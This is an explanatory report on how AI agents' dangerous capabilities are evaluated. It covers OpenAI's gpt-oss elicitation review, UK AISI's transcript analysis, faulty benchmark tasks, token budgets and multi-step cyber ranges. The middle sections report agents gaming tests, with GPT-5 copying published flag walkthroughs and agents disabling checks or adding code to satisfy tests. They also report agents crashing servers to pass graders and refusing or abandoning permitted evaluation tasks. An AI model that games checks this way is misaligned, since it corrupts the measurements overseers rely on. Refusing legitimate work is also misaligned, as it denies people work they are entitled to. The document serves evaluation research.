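Wallace and colleagues also list reasons they may have missed some of the model's ability in either field. Their training data was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also hadn't tried further pretraining, which might add knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. However, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on more biology, which is some evidence that the filtering did not have a large effect.

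The comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. If o3 was closer to High than OpenAI believed, a model slightly below o3 would be too. METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. It trailed the experts only on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to correct faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI later added a test of similar skills, and o3 fell short on that too. By then OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

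### What the reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. They read a draft of the paper, saw private details of the training data and the results of an earlier trial on o4-mini, and questioned OpenAI's researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent.

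METR made seventeen of the recommendations and believes OpenAI carried out five of METR's six urgent ones. Several of these improved the elicitation directly. OpenAI added training data closer to ProtocolQA, defined the attacker's resources more clearly, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. It also corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had been inflating scores, and retested all the models.

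OpenAI rejected a proposal to run every test with a scaffold that picks the best of several answers. It had tried such scaffolds in some experiments and expected little gain from using them in the others. That was a reasonable use of limited time, but it meant that some experiments omitted a method an attacker could easily try.

METR's main remaining concern was the definition of the High category. It had asked which scores would put a model there and why. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it didn't share. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far it was from the level that would have changed OpenAI's decision.

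The review was also limited. METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it didn't assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, so OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison of the draft and final papers, but it says its conclusions stayed the same.

### Why an open release is the hardest case

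A company that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat its tests every few months. If someone publishes a better scaffold or training method, the company can try it and add safeguards if the scores rise too far. In Redwood Research's account, this makes the premise about later methods manageable, because each result only has to remain valid until the next test.

A company that has published a model's weights can still repeat the tests, but it can't do much about the results because users keep their copies. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't add safeguards to gpt-oss or withdraw access. Its estimate therefore has to allow for every method that anyone will invent while the model is useful. Redwood Research doubts that any company can assemble a team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. Outsiders have already got better results from these models, as Fort did with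 gpt-oss-20b.

An attacker can also misuse an open model that someone else has improved, a case OpenAI's study didn't cover. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result. An attacker with very little money could then download an ability that cost far more to create than OpenAI had assumed any attacker could spend.

A developer can forecast such improvements and leave a safety margin, as METR and Davidson et al. had proposed for other tests. Since OpenAI hasn't published its thresholds, outsiders can't judge how large a margin it left for gpt-oss.

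OpenAI also had an argument that depends less on such forecasts. It compared its fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with three models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them came close to gpt-oss. If a later method improves all these models by about the same amount, publishing gpt-oss still adds little to what attackers can do. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, and with it the risk added by the release.

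Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their approach before publishing weights, and some policies now call for fine-tuned test models. Other developers can't copy the study exactly, because OpenAI kept some of its data and its training system private, and a small company may not be able to afford a similar effort. But they could easily adopt the comparison with existing open models. Its weakness, as Wallace and colleagues warn, is that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of ability even if each one is only slightly better than the last.

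## Reading agent transcripts to find false failures

A model that hides an ability may leave no sign of it in its answers. Refusals, broken tools and wrong answer keys are easier to catch because they usually leave traces in the transcript, the full record of an agent's attempt. In its 2024 guidelines, METR told testers to read transcripts and look for spurious failures, the ones with an easy fix. But a single transcript can be as long as a novel, and one round of tests can produce thousands of them. In October 2025, UK AISI published a study of 6,390 transcripts from its own hacking tests, which it had searched using both human reading and automatic checks.

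### Nine models and 71 hacking tasks

The institute had run nine models from two developers on 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts at each task. The developers had released the models between February 2024 and May 2025. AISI doesn't name the models but labels them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, from oldest to newest for each developer.

All the models ran in a ReAct scaffold. They had a command line, Python, two programs for analysing software without its source code, and a tool for submitting flags, with no limit on submissions. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. If a model wrote a message without using a tool, the scaffold automatically prompted it to continue.

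Success rose steadily with model release date. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, including a few that AISI rates as expert level. That was two to four times as many tasks as the models from early 2024 had solved.

### From reading to counting

AISI's researchers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. B4 and B5 sometimes refused. A1, B2 and B3 worked for a while and then gave up, for instance by declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. A4 kept switching between approaches, and B1 got stuck repeating itself.

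This gave the researchers an idea of what to measure across all 6,390 transcripts. They started with length, which only requires counting messages. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and the shorter ones were usually successes. But about 30% of B4's transcripts had around 800 messages, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model typically entered these refusals into the tool for submitting flags.

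Counts of tool use showed the same problem. B4 called the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or roughly 85 times per attempt, although the tool only checks whether a flag is correct. The scaffold probably made this worse. It treated each refusal as a wrong flag and told the model so, and the model then refused again.

B1, B2 and B3 used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, so the scaffold kept sending them reminders to continue, which took up space in their context windows. The median message from A1, B2 and B3 had nearly 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. On ten tasks that no model solved, these three wrote longer messages as the attempt went on, and they tended to stop using their tools when they wrote at length.

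In a message that began "My dearest friend", A1 wrote that it couldn't go on because it had no access to the program it was supposed to analyse. A tester has to check a claim like that. If the program was missing, the task was faulty, but if it was there, the model gave up too early.

The researchers also checked whether the reasoning models were reasoning. They had set reasoning effort to "high" and allowed up to 4,096 reasoning tokens per message. B4 and B5 used about as many tokens for reasoning as for their output, but A3 and A4 used hardly any for reasoning.

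### Keyword searches and a model as reader

Keyword searches then found a standard refusal phrase in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a warning that the request had broken the developer's usage policy in 31% of B5's. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter summary, gives only the figures of 10% for refusals and roughly 30% for policy warnings, and attributes them to two different agents, although both come from B5. It omits B4, the most serious case.

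Finally, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4.1, check the agents' messages one at a time for particular statements, such as a claim that the task was unsolvable. They had first tried giving it whole transcripts, but found single messages more reliable. In the failed attempts they scanned, between 20% and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 contained a claim that the task couldn't be solved, a request for more information or instructions to the user.

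The scan found almost nothing wrong with B5, even though the keyword search had found refusals or policy warnings in a substantial share of its transcripts. GPT-4.1 had read only a small selection of tasks, and B5's refusals were apparently in others. AISI still needed the scan, because the keyword search alone would have missed most of the models that gave up politely in their own words.

### Which scores the findings undermined

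The refusals lowered B4's score the most. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks the model had never attempted, and that B4's pass rate might have been much higher.

How much higher depends partly on how the refusals were spread across tasks. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any task each time it tries. With ten attempts, it should solve about 89% of the tasks at least once. If it refuses three attempts at every task, it still has seven left and solves 79%. But if it refuses all ten attempts at 30% of the tasks, it solves only 62%, although the total number of refusals is the same. B4 seems to have been closer to the second case. It hardly used the command line or Python on seven of the ten tasks that no model solved, a far higher share than its overall refusal rate would suggest.

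The findings also weaken the comparison between older and newer models. The newest models, A4 and B5, followed the scaffold's instructions more reliably than most of the others, apart from B5's refusals. Some of their lead may therefore come from working through the whole attempt rather than knowing more about hacking. This matters to anyone who uses such scores to forecast how fast hacking ability is growing.

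A3 and A4 wrote very little reasoning even though the reasoning setting was "high", so their scores don't show how they perform when they reason at length. AISI's results don't show whether more reasoning would have helped, or whether the models wrote little because the tasks needed little.

AISI says it didn't rerun any attempts with the faults fixed, so it couldn't tell which problems would disappear with a different prompt, a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals) or a better scaffold. A model that gives up after 300 messages may be quitting too early, or it may be right to stop because it has nothing left to try.

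Some faults are hard to recognize in a transcript. At each step, AISI's scaffold sent the model its earlier messages but not its earlier reasoning. OpenAI later tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, including this one. AISI didn't test whether the omission mattered for these models, and counting refusals or tool calls would not have revealed it.

### Faulty tasks in τ-bench Airline

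In AISI's study, the false failures came from how the models behaved in the scaffold. False failures can also come from tasks that are impossible to pass. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) examined τ-bench Airline, a customer service test in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and has to follow the airline's written policy.

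An airline needs an agent that succeeds every time, so the usual measure is pass∧k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds. If an agent has an 80% chance of success per attempt, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, but its pass∧5 is 0.8^5, or 33%. A high pass@5 helps a hacker who can keep trying, but not a customer who gets one attempt at a refund.

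To estimate pass∧k, testers run each task i a number of times, n_i, count the successes, c_i, and average over all T tasks:

pass∧k = (1/T) × Σ C(c_i, k) / C(n_i, k)

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the recorded ones all succeeded. With five attempts per task and k = 5, a task scores 1 if all five succeeded and 0 otherwise, so a single unfair failure sets the task's score to 0.

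Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of failed runs, along with the policy and the answer key, and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The researchers then checked every task themselves.

They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and in one of these the simulated customer mixed up the direction of the flights. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. One tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

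Removing these 25 tasks raised the average pass∧5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original score had understated the agents' reliability on the sound tasks by nearly half.

The two averages also imply the agents' score on the faulty tasks. A score of 20.8% on all 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 fully reliable tasks, and 40.0% on the remaining 25 is equivalent to 10. The 25 faulty tasks had therefore contributed only 0.4 of a task, a pass∧5 of 1.6%. Nearly all of the rise came from removing tasks that no agent could reliably pass.

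The faulty tasks might also be harder than the others, so the 40% is not an estimate of how the agents would do on all 50 tasks after repairs. Choosing which tasks to inspect by their low scores also carries some risk, since removing the lowest-scoring tasks from any test raises the average. The documented faults are a good answer to this concern, as is an earlier check of the same benchmark by a team at Amazon, which flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them among the 25. Kirgis and colleagues discovered that work only after finishing their own.

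### Scoring errors that appear when agents improve

The whole field had used the same flawed τ-bench tasks. A scoring error can also mainly affect the best models, as happened on CORE-Bench. This benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output.

Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% within about a week of publication. Nicholas Carlini had told the benchmark's team that the model did much better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold. Switching to Claude Code alone raised the score to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%, leaving two failed tasks.

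The scaffold therefore contributed 36 points and the grading 17. A bigger budget doesn't explain the first gain, because the run in Claude Code cost about $87, while the runs that scored 42% cost more than $150, according to the leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard*. But Claude Code didn't help every model. These are the scores before any correction of the grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
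| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Kapoor wasn't sure why. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. A tester who used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse at this work than Opus 4.1.

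The grading errors came partly from an attempt to be fair. The benchmark's creators knew that results can vary slightly between runs, so they ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. For three runs, the standard formula for such an interval is:

mean ± 4.97 × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the three results. If the code gives the same result each time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. An agent then failed if its computer rounded the last decimal place differently. Other tasks were vague enough to allow a valid answer that the grader didn't accept. The team found eight tasks with these problems, and removed a ninth because the paper's data was no longer online.

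When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, and nobody noticed the grading errors. An agent can only lose points to a grading error on tasks it would otherwise have passed. If 8 of 45 tasks are faulty, an agent that can do 20% of the tasks loses about 3.6 points on average. An agent that can do 95% loses about 17, as Opus 4.5 did. Errors like these lower the strongest models' scores the most, and those are the models safety testers most need to measure correctly.

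METR had a similar problem with HCAST, a collection of software tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a bug in the scoring understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR revised 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was wrong, or agents could easily cheat on them.

### When review lowers a score

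Reading transcripts can also expose successes that an agent didn't earn. In *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. By this definition, an agent can cheat without breaking any rule it has been told about. CAISI searched its old transcripts and confirmed cases on three benchmarks:

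| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of transcripts with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking contests) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Looked up a later version of the code that contained the repair | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or added code to satisfy the tests | At least 0.2% |
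| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server by overloading it | At least 4.8% |

In one Cybench attempt, GPT-5 downloaded a published solution, searched it for text in the format of a flag and submitted what it found. CAISI found three such successes by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the other models it checked. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic grader counted this as a success.

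These shares are small, and correcting them would barely change most models' scores. The effect is larger where a benchmark has one loophole that many agents find. On CVE-Bench, several models passed the same few tasks through such a loophole. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that two major fixes stopped agents from cheating and lowered their success rates. Looking up answers can also have a larger effect. CAISI's *Background* mentions a Scale AI test in which models did about 15% worse after testers blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

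Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model that CAISI checked on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, and none guessed correctly. A tester who deducted points for every attempt would therefore lower the scores of models that had gained nothing by cheating.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. GPT-5 succeeded on Cybench by finding a walkthrough, which doesn't show that it could have broken into a system nobody had written about. Someone could object that the success should still count, since a real hacker would also look for published solutions. Finding them does help an attacker whose target has a well-documented flaw.

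But closing a loophole can create false failures. CAISI saw agents using the internet for legitimate reasons, such as installing software, reading documentation or consulting a public database of factorised numbers for cryptography tasks. As a compromise, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but lets agents in its hacking tests install software and visit a list of approved sites.

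CAISI also rewrote its instructions. On CVE-Bench, it had told agents not to look up extra details about the flaw, though it considered downloading and studying the program's source code reasonable. An agent that obeyed strictly might therefore have failed a task that a less obedient agent passed by using the source code. In the new prompt, CAISI explicitly allows agents to use the source code and warns them that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure.

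### Tools and a published method

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a review system that CAISI built because it had too many transcripts to read by hand. Three language models check each transcript against a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with an "other" category for anything new. They also receive the original score and the intended solution. Each model outputs its findings, the relevant messages and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a detection if the average confidence is at least 5. Its staff then checked every successful case in its report.

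Giving the reviewers the intended solution helped a good deal, because flags can be hidden in strange places and reviewers without the solution often mistook a legitimate one for a shortcut. CAISI also found it useful to start with reviewers that reported too much, such as any use of the internet, and then remove the false alarms. This takes more work at first but is less likely to miss unexpected kinds of cheating.

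By April 2026, testers had a shared method. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, combine the experience of AISI, CAISI, METR, RAND and several other groups. Their steps are:

1. Decide what the analysis is for, such as checking whether a low score is valid.
2. Collect the transcripts in a database and remove incomplete runs.
3. Read some of them, including successes, failures and unusually short or long attempts.
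4. Turn the general question into something observable, such as whether the agent refused.
5. Build a scanner, which may be a simple text search or a language model with written criteria.
6. Compare the scanner's labels with human labels.
7. Use the results, for example to rerun the attempts in which the agent refused.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the steps on Cybench, where scores had been unexpectedly low. They read a few transcripts and found agents that called a necessary step too dangerous. They then searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found some more cases, but newer and older models worded their refusals differently, and some refusals contained none of the search terms.

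The researchers therefore wrote criteria for a language model to sort transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusal. At first, the scanner sometimes started solving the hacking task itself instead of labelling the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt to clarify its job. When they checked its labels, they noticed that some agents had abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the avoidance category, which would also have covered much of what A1, B2 and B3 did in AISI's study.

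AISI and the company Meridian Labs built a free tool for this work, Inspect Scout. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, it can process thousands of transcripts in parallel and comes with ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that the model knows it is being tested, and commands that failed because a program wasn't installed. The last of these would have found a problem that Palisade fixed by hand in its work on InterCode-CTF. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that CAISI helped design some of the tool's features.

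Scout builds on Inspect, AISI's software for running tests. METR switched to Inspect from its own system, Vivaria, in January 2026. Shared software makes transcripts easier to compare, but switching also changed the test set-up. When METR ran five models on the same tasks in both systems, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR thought its old scaffold had probably brought out slightly more of these two models' capabilities.

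### Who gets to read the transcripts

Some faults are found only because outsiders can read the transcripts. SWE-bench publishes the transcripts behind its leaderboard, so after users discovered that agents could find the repaired code in a project's version history, others could check how far this had affected earlier results. CAISI learned from other testers' published transcripts that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had been online. The benchmark's documentation was unclear about whether agents should have access.

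Publishing the transcript of a successful attempt reveals the solution, which a later model may memorise in training or find during a test. CORE-Bench's leaderboard offers its transcripts as encrypted files with instructions for opening them, which at least makes accidental copying less likely. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent testers controlled access to the rest.

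AISI published its counts but not the 6,390 transcripts, and it kept the tasks and the models' names private. This protects the tasks for future use, but it also means outsiders can't find out which public model B4 was, or whether earlier claims about its hacking ability were based on attempts in which it had only apologised.

### What review costs

The most practical objection to reading transcripts is the cost. AISI paid about £300 to have GPT-4.1 check 90 transcripts for ten statements. At that rate, checking all 6,390 would have cost about £21,000. This is an overestimate, because the 90 were failed attempts that had used their full token budget. The bill could be much higher for long attempts and expensive models, and a tester with a fixed budget might prefer to run more tasks.

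But more runs wouldn't have helped with B4, because it would probably have refused those too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers usually learn more from reading a few transcripts closely than from doing more runs. AISI's experience supports this, since it found its most serious problem by counting messages and searching for a phrase, which cost almost nothing. A sensible order is to start with the counts, read a few unusual transcripts, and pay for a language model only after the tester knows what to look for.

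### How far to trust an automatic reader

A language model used to review an agent's transcripts may produce unreliable labels, just as the agent's score may be unreliable, so somebody has to test the reviewer too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a text is much easier than carrying out a long task. The available results suggest that this depends on the behaviour.

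Refusals seem to be easy. In the Cybench example, Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether an agent refused. F1 combines precision (the share of the scanner's detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That result comes from one worked example with a single researcher's labels, so it is probably close to the best that testers can expect. It is also unclear which model did the scanning, because the account names GPT-5 as the scanner but gives the score for Claude Sonnet 4.

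Judging whether a τ-bench task was faulty proved much harder. Kirgis and colleagues compared four sets of labels and treated their own as correct:

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Correctly flagged | Faulty tasks missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers | 24 | 20 | 5 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 1 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 2 | 0.77 |

The models missed very few faulty tasks, but one wrongly flagged 9 sound tasks and the other 12. If Kirgis and colleagues had accepted every task that GPT-5 flagged, they would have thrown out 35 of 50 tasks, a third of which were sound. The same labels would have worked well for choosing which tasks a person should examine.

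The comparison may slightly overstate how well the models agree with humans, because the researchers had seen automatic labels before making their own. The two human teams gave the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks, a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. Against the same human labels, Sonnet 4.5 had a kappa of 0.60 and GPT-5 had 0.44. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks themselves, since people can reasonably differ on whether an instruction is ambiguous.

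How accurate a transcript reader has to be depends on its use. Someone looking for a rare and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, can tolerate many false alarms because a person can check each one. A tester who wants to report the share of failures that were refusals, such as 12%, needs a reader with few false alarms and few misses. In both cases, people also have to check some of the transcripts the reader didn't flag to find out what it missed.

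### Correcting in both directions

A tester who reviews only failures can only raise a score. Kirgis and colleagues' review of τ-bench had this limitation, because they instructed the automatic reader to stop if the agent had passed. Kapoor mentions that the benchmark had also counted some empty responses as successes. On CORE-Bench, the team regraded by hand the answers Opus 4.5 gave in Claude Code, but the leaderboard gives no manually checked scores for the other entries. Comparing Opus 4.5's 95% with Opus 4.1's 51% therefore exaggerates the difference.

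The size of the bias is easy to work out. Let n be the number of runs and s the successes, c of which involved cheating. Let f be the number of spurious failures. If testers fix the faults, close the loopholes and rerun both groups, and if a share r of the cheating runs and a share q of the spurious failures then succeed honestly, the corrected score is:

(s − c + r × c + q × f) / n

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, 4 of them by cheating, and 12 of its failures are spurious. The tester reruns the 4 cheating runs and the 12 spurious failures, and half of each group succeeds. The corrected score is 44%. A tester who reviewed only the failures would report 46%, and one who only counted the cheating runs as failures would report 36%. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating runs as failures would underrate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly.

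Testers' interests can bias corrections in either direction. A company gains from finding false failures when it wants to advertise a model, but may prefer a lower score when it tests for dangerous abilities. Reading a random sample of both successes and failures, chosen before anyone sees the totals, would guard against this. Safety tests may still warrant a closer reading of the failures, as in METR's guidelines.

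METR's revision of its tasks moved its estimates in both directions. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR had also added 73 new tasks, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from correcting faults.

Even if reviewers read every transcript correctly, an error later in the analysis can make the result wrong. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the statistical model that turns success rates into time horizons. Fixing it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% without changing the score of any attempt.

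## Token budgets and the UK AI Security Institute's tests, 2026

Some attempts fail only because the agent runs out of tokens while still making progress, so a reviewer finds no mistake in the transcript. For years testers could ignore such cases without missing much. The performance of METR's GPT-4 agents had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, and older models generally lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes or planned badly, so a bigger budget mostly led to more of the same errors. Capping tokens also kept tests affordable and made results comparable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that bigger budgets began to help more in hacking tests around November 2025, and that the newest models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

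### Fifty million tokens or a thousand turns

AISI did this work with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models. Each tested older and newer models on some of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the limit in its earlier transcript study, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model can hold 50 million tokens in its context window, so AISI used automatic summaries (compaction), and Irregular did something similar.

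Both older and newer models did better with larger token budgets, but the newer ones improved more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

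success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(budget)

As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The success rate rises by an average of about 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. The first doubling adds 2 million tokens per attempt. At that rate, gaining another 5.4 points beyond 30% would take an extra 50 million.

Single attempts were still cheap. AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to $20 on most of the hard ones, with a few close to $100. Repeated attempts are more expensive. At $10 each, ten attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's transcript study would cost about $7,100 per model.

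AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. Older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, so the models clearly contributed. But an agent without compaction would have had trouble using 50 million tokens, so some testers may need to change their software before a higher cap makes any difference.

### The Last Ones

Most capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time. To test longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. The best known is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The agent starts without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally copy data from a protected database. AISI first estimated that this would take a human expert 14 hours, and later raised the estimate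 to 20.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the agent. The 59% seems to be a relative increase in steps, because Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in a later test with 100 million tokens. On this cyber range, newer models added about eight steps over eighteen months, and the tenfold increase in budget added about six more.

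None of the seven models finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had used to find flaws in real software, was the first model to finish it. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

A newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI's later count was 3.

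No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have given every model, including Mythos Preview, a completion rate of zero. Opus 4.6 had the same 100 million tokens and never finished, so the budget alone wasn't enough.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and the increase from 3 to 6 successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because the earlier one had failed to complete that range.

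The ranges are also easier than a well-run company network, because nobody defends them and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes tests on other simulated networks in which AI agents played the defenders. Attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without defenders and 0% to 55% of the time with them. A large token budget may well help less on a defended network, because every extra command is another chance of getting caught.

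### Where scores kept rising and where they levelled off

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hacking was a special case, using six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in other fields. It also reused AISI's results, from a partly different set of models, on 71 hacking tasks and The Last Ones.

The UK AI Security Institute used one simple ReAct scaffold and departed from normal practice by raising the token budget, adding compaction, and letting the agent submit up to 999 answers per attempt. A second model ended the attempt if the agent kept submitting the same answer. In one condition, the agent learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, while in the other it learned only that the answer had been saved. Each model had five attempts per task in each condition.

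These are the average gains from going beyond the budgets that other testers typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
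| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is shaky, because the sample had only 12 problems and 11.7 points is little more than one of them.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues started from the top of the range of typical budgets, where most of that rise had already happened. Testers who allow 7 or 16 million tokens on software tasks would gain very little from a larger budget, at least with this scaffold, but those who allow 1 million may gain a lot.

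To decide whether a score had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

The slope is the number of points a model would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if its score kept rising at the same rate. A slope below 1 point counted as flat. A model that scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million has a slope of about 10, so its 43% is only a lower bound.

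By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it was stuck. The newer Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a much higher level.

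On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing time helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can try out an exploit or run the code it writes, but it has no way to test its answer to a medical question. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious, since the automatic grader or the scaffold could also have held the scores down.

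With large token budgets, newer models generally solved harder tasks, and did so more consistently. Their gains in token efficiency were smaller and less regular. A low cap therefore tends to hide the kind of progress recent models have made.

### What the cap did to forecasts

AISI also uses its hacking tasks to estimate time horizons. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Both figures come from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI knew that the cap understated what models could do, but kept it so that results could be compared over time. Without the cap, the newest models also solved so many tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

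A cap distorts a time horizon more than an ordinary score, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI took the cheapest successful attempt at each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled person would need:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^c, with c between about 0.7 and 1

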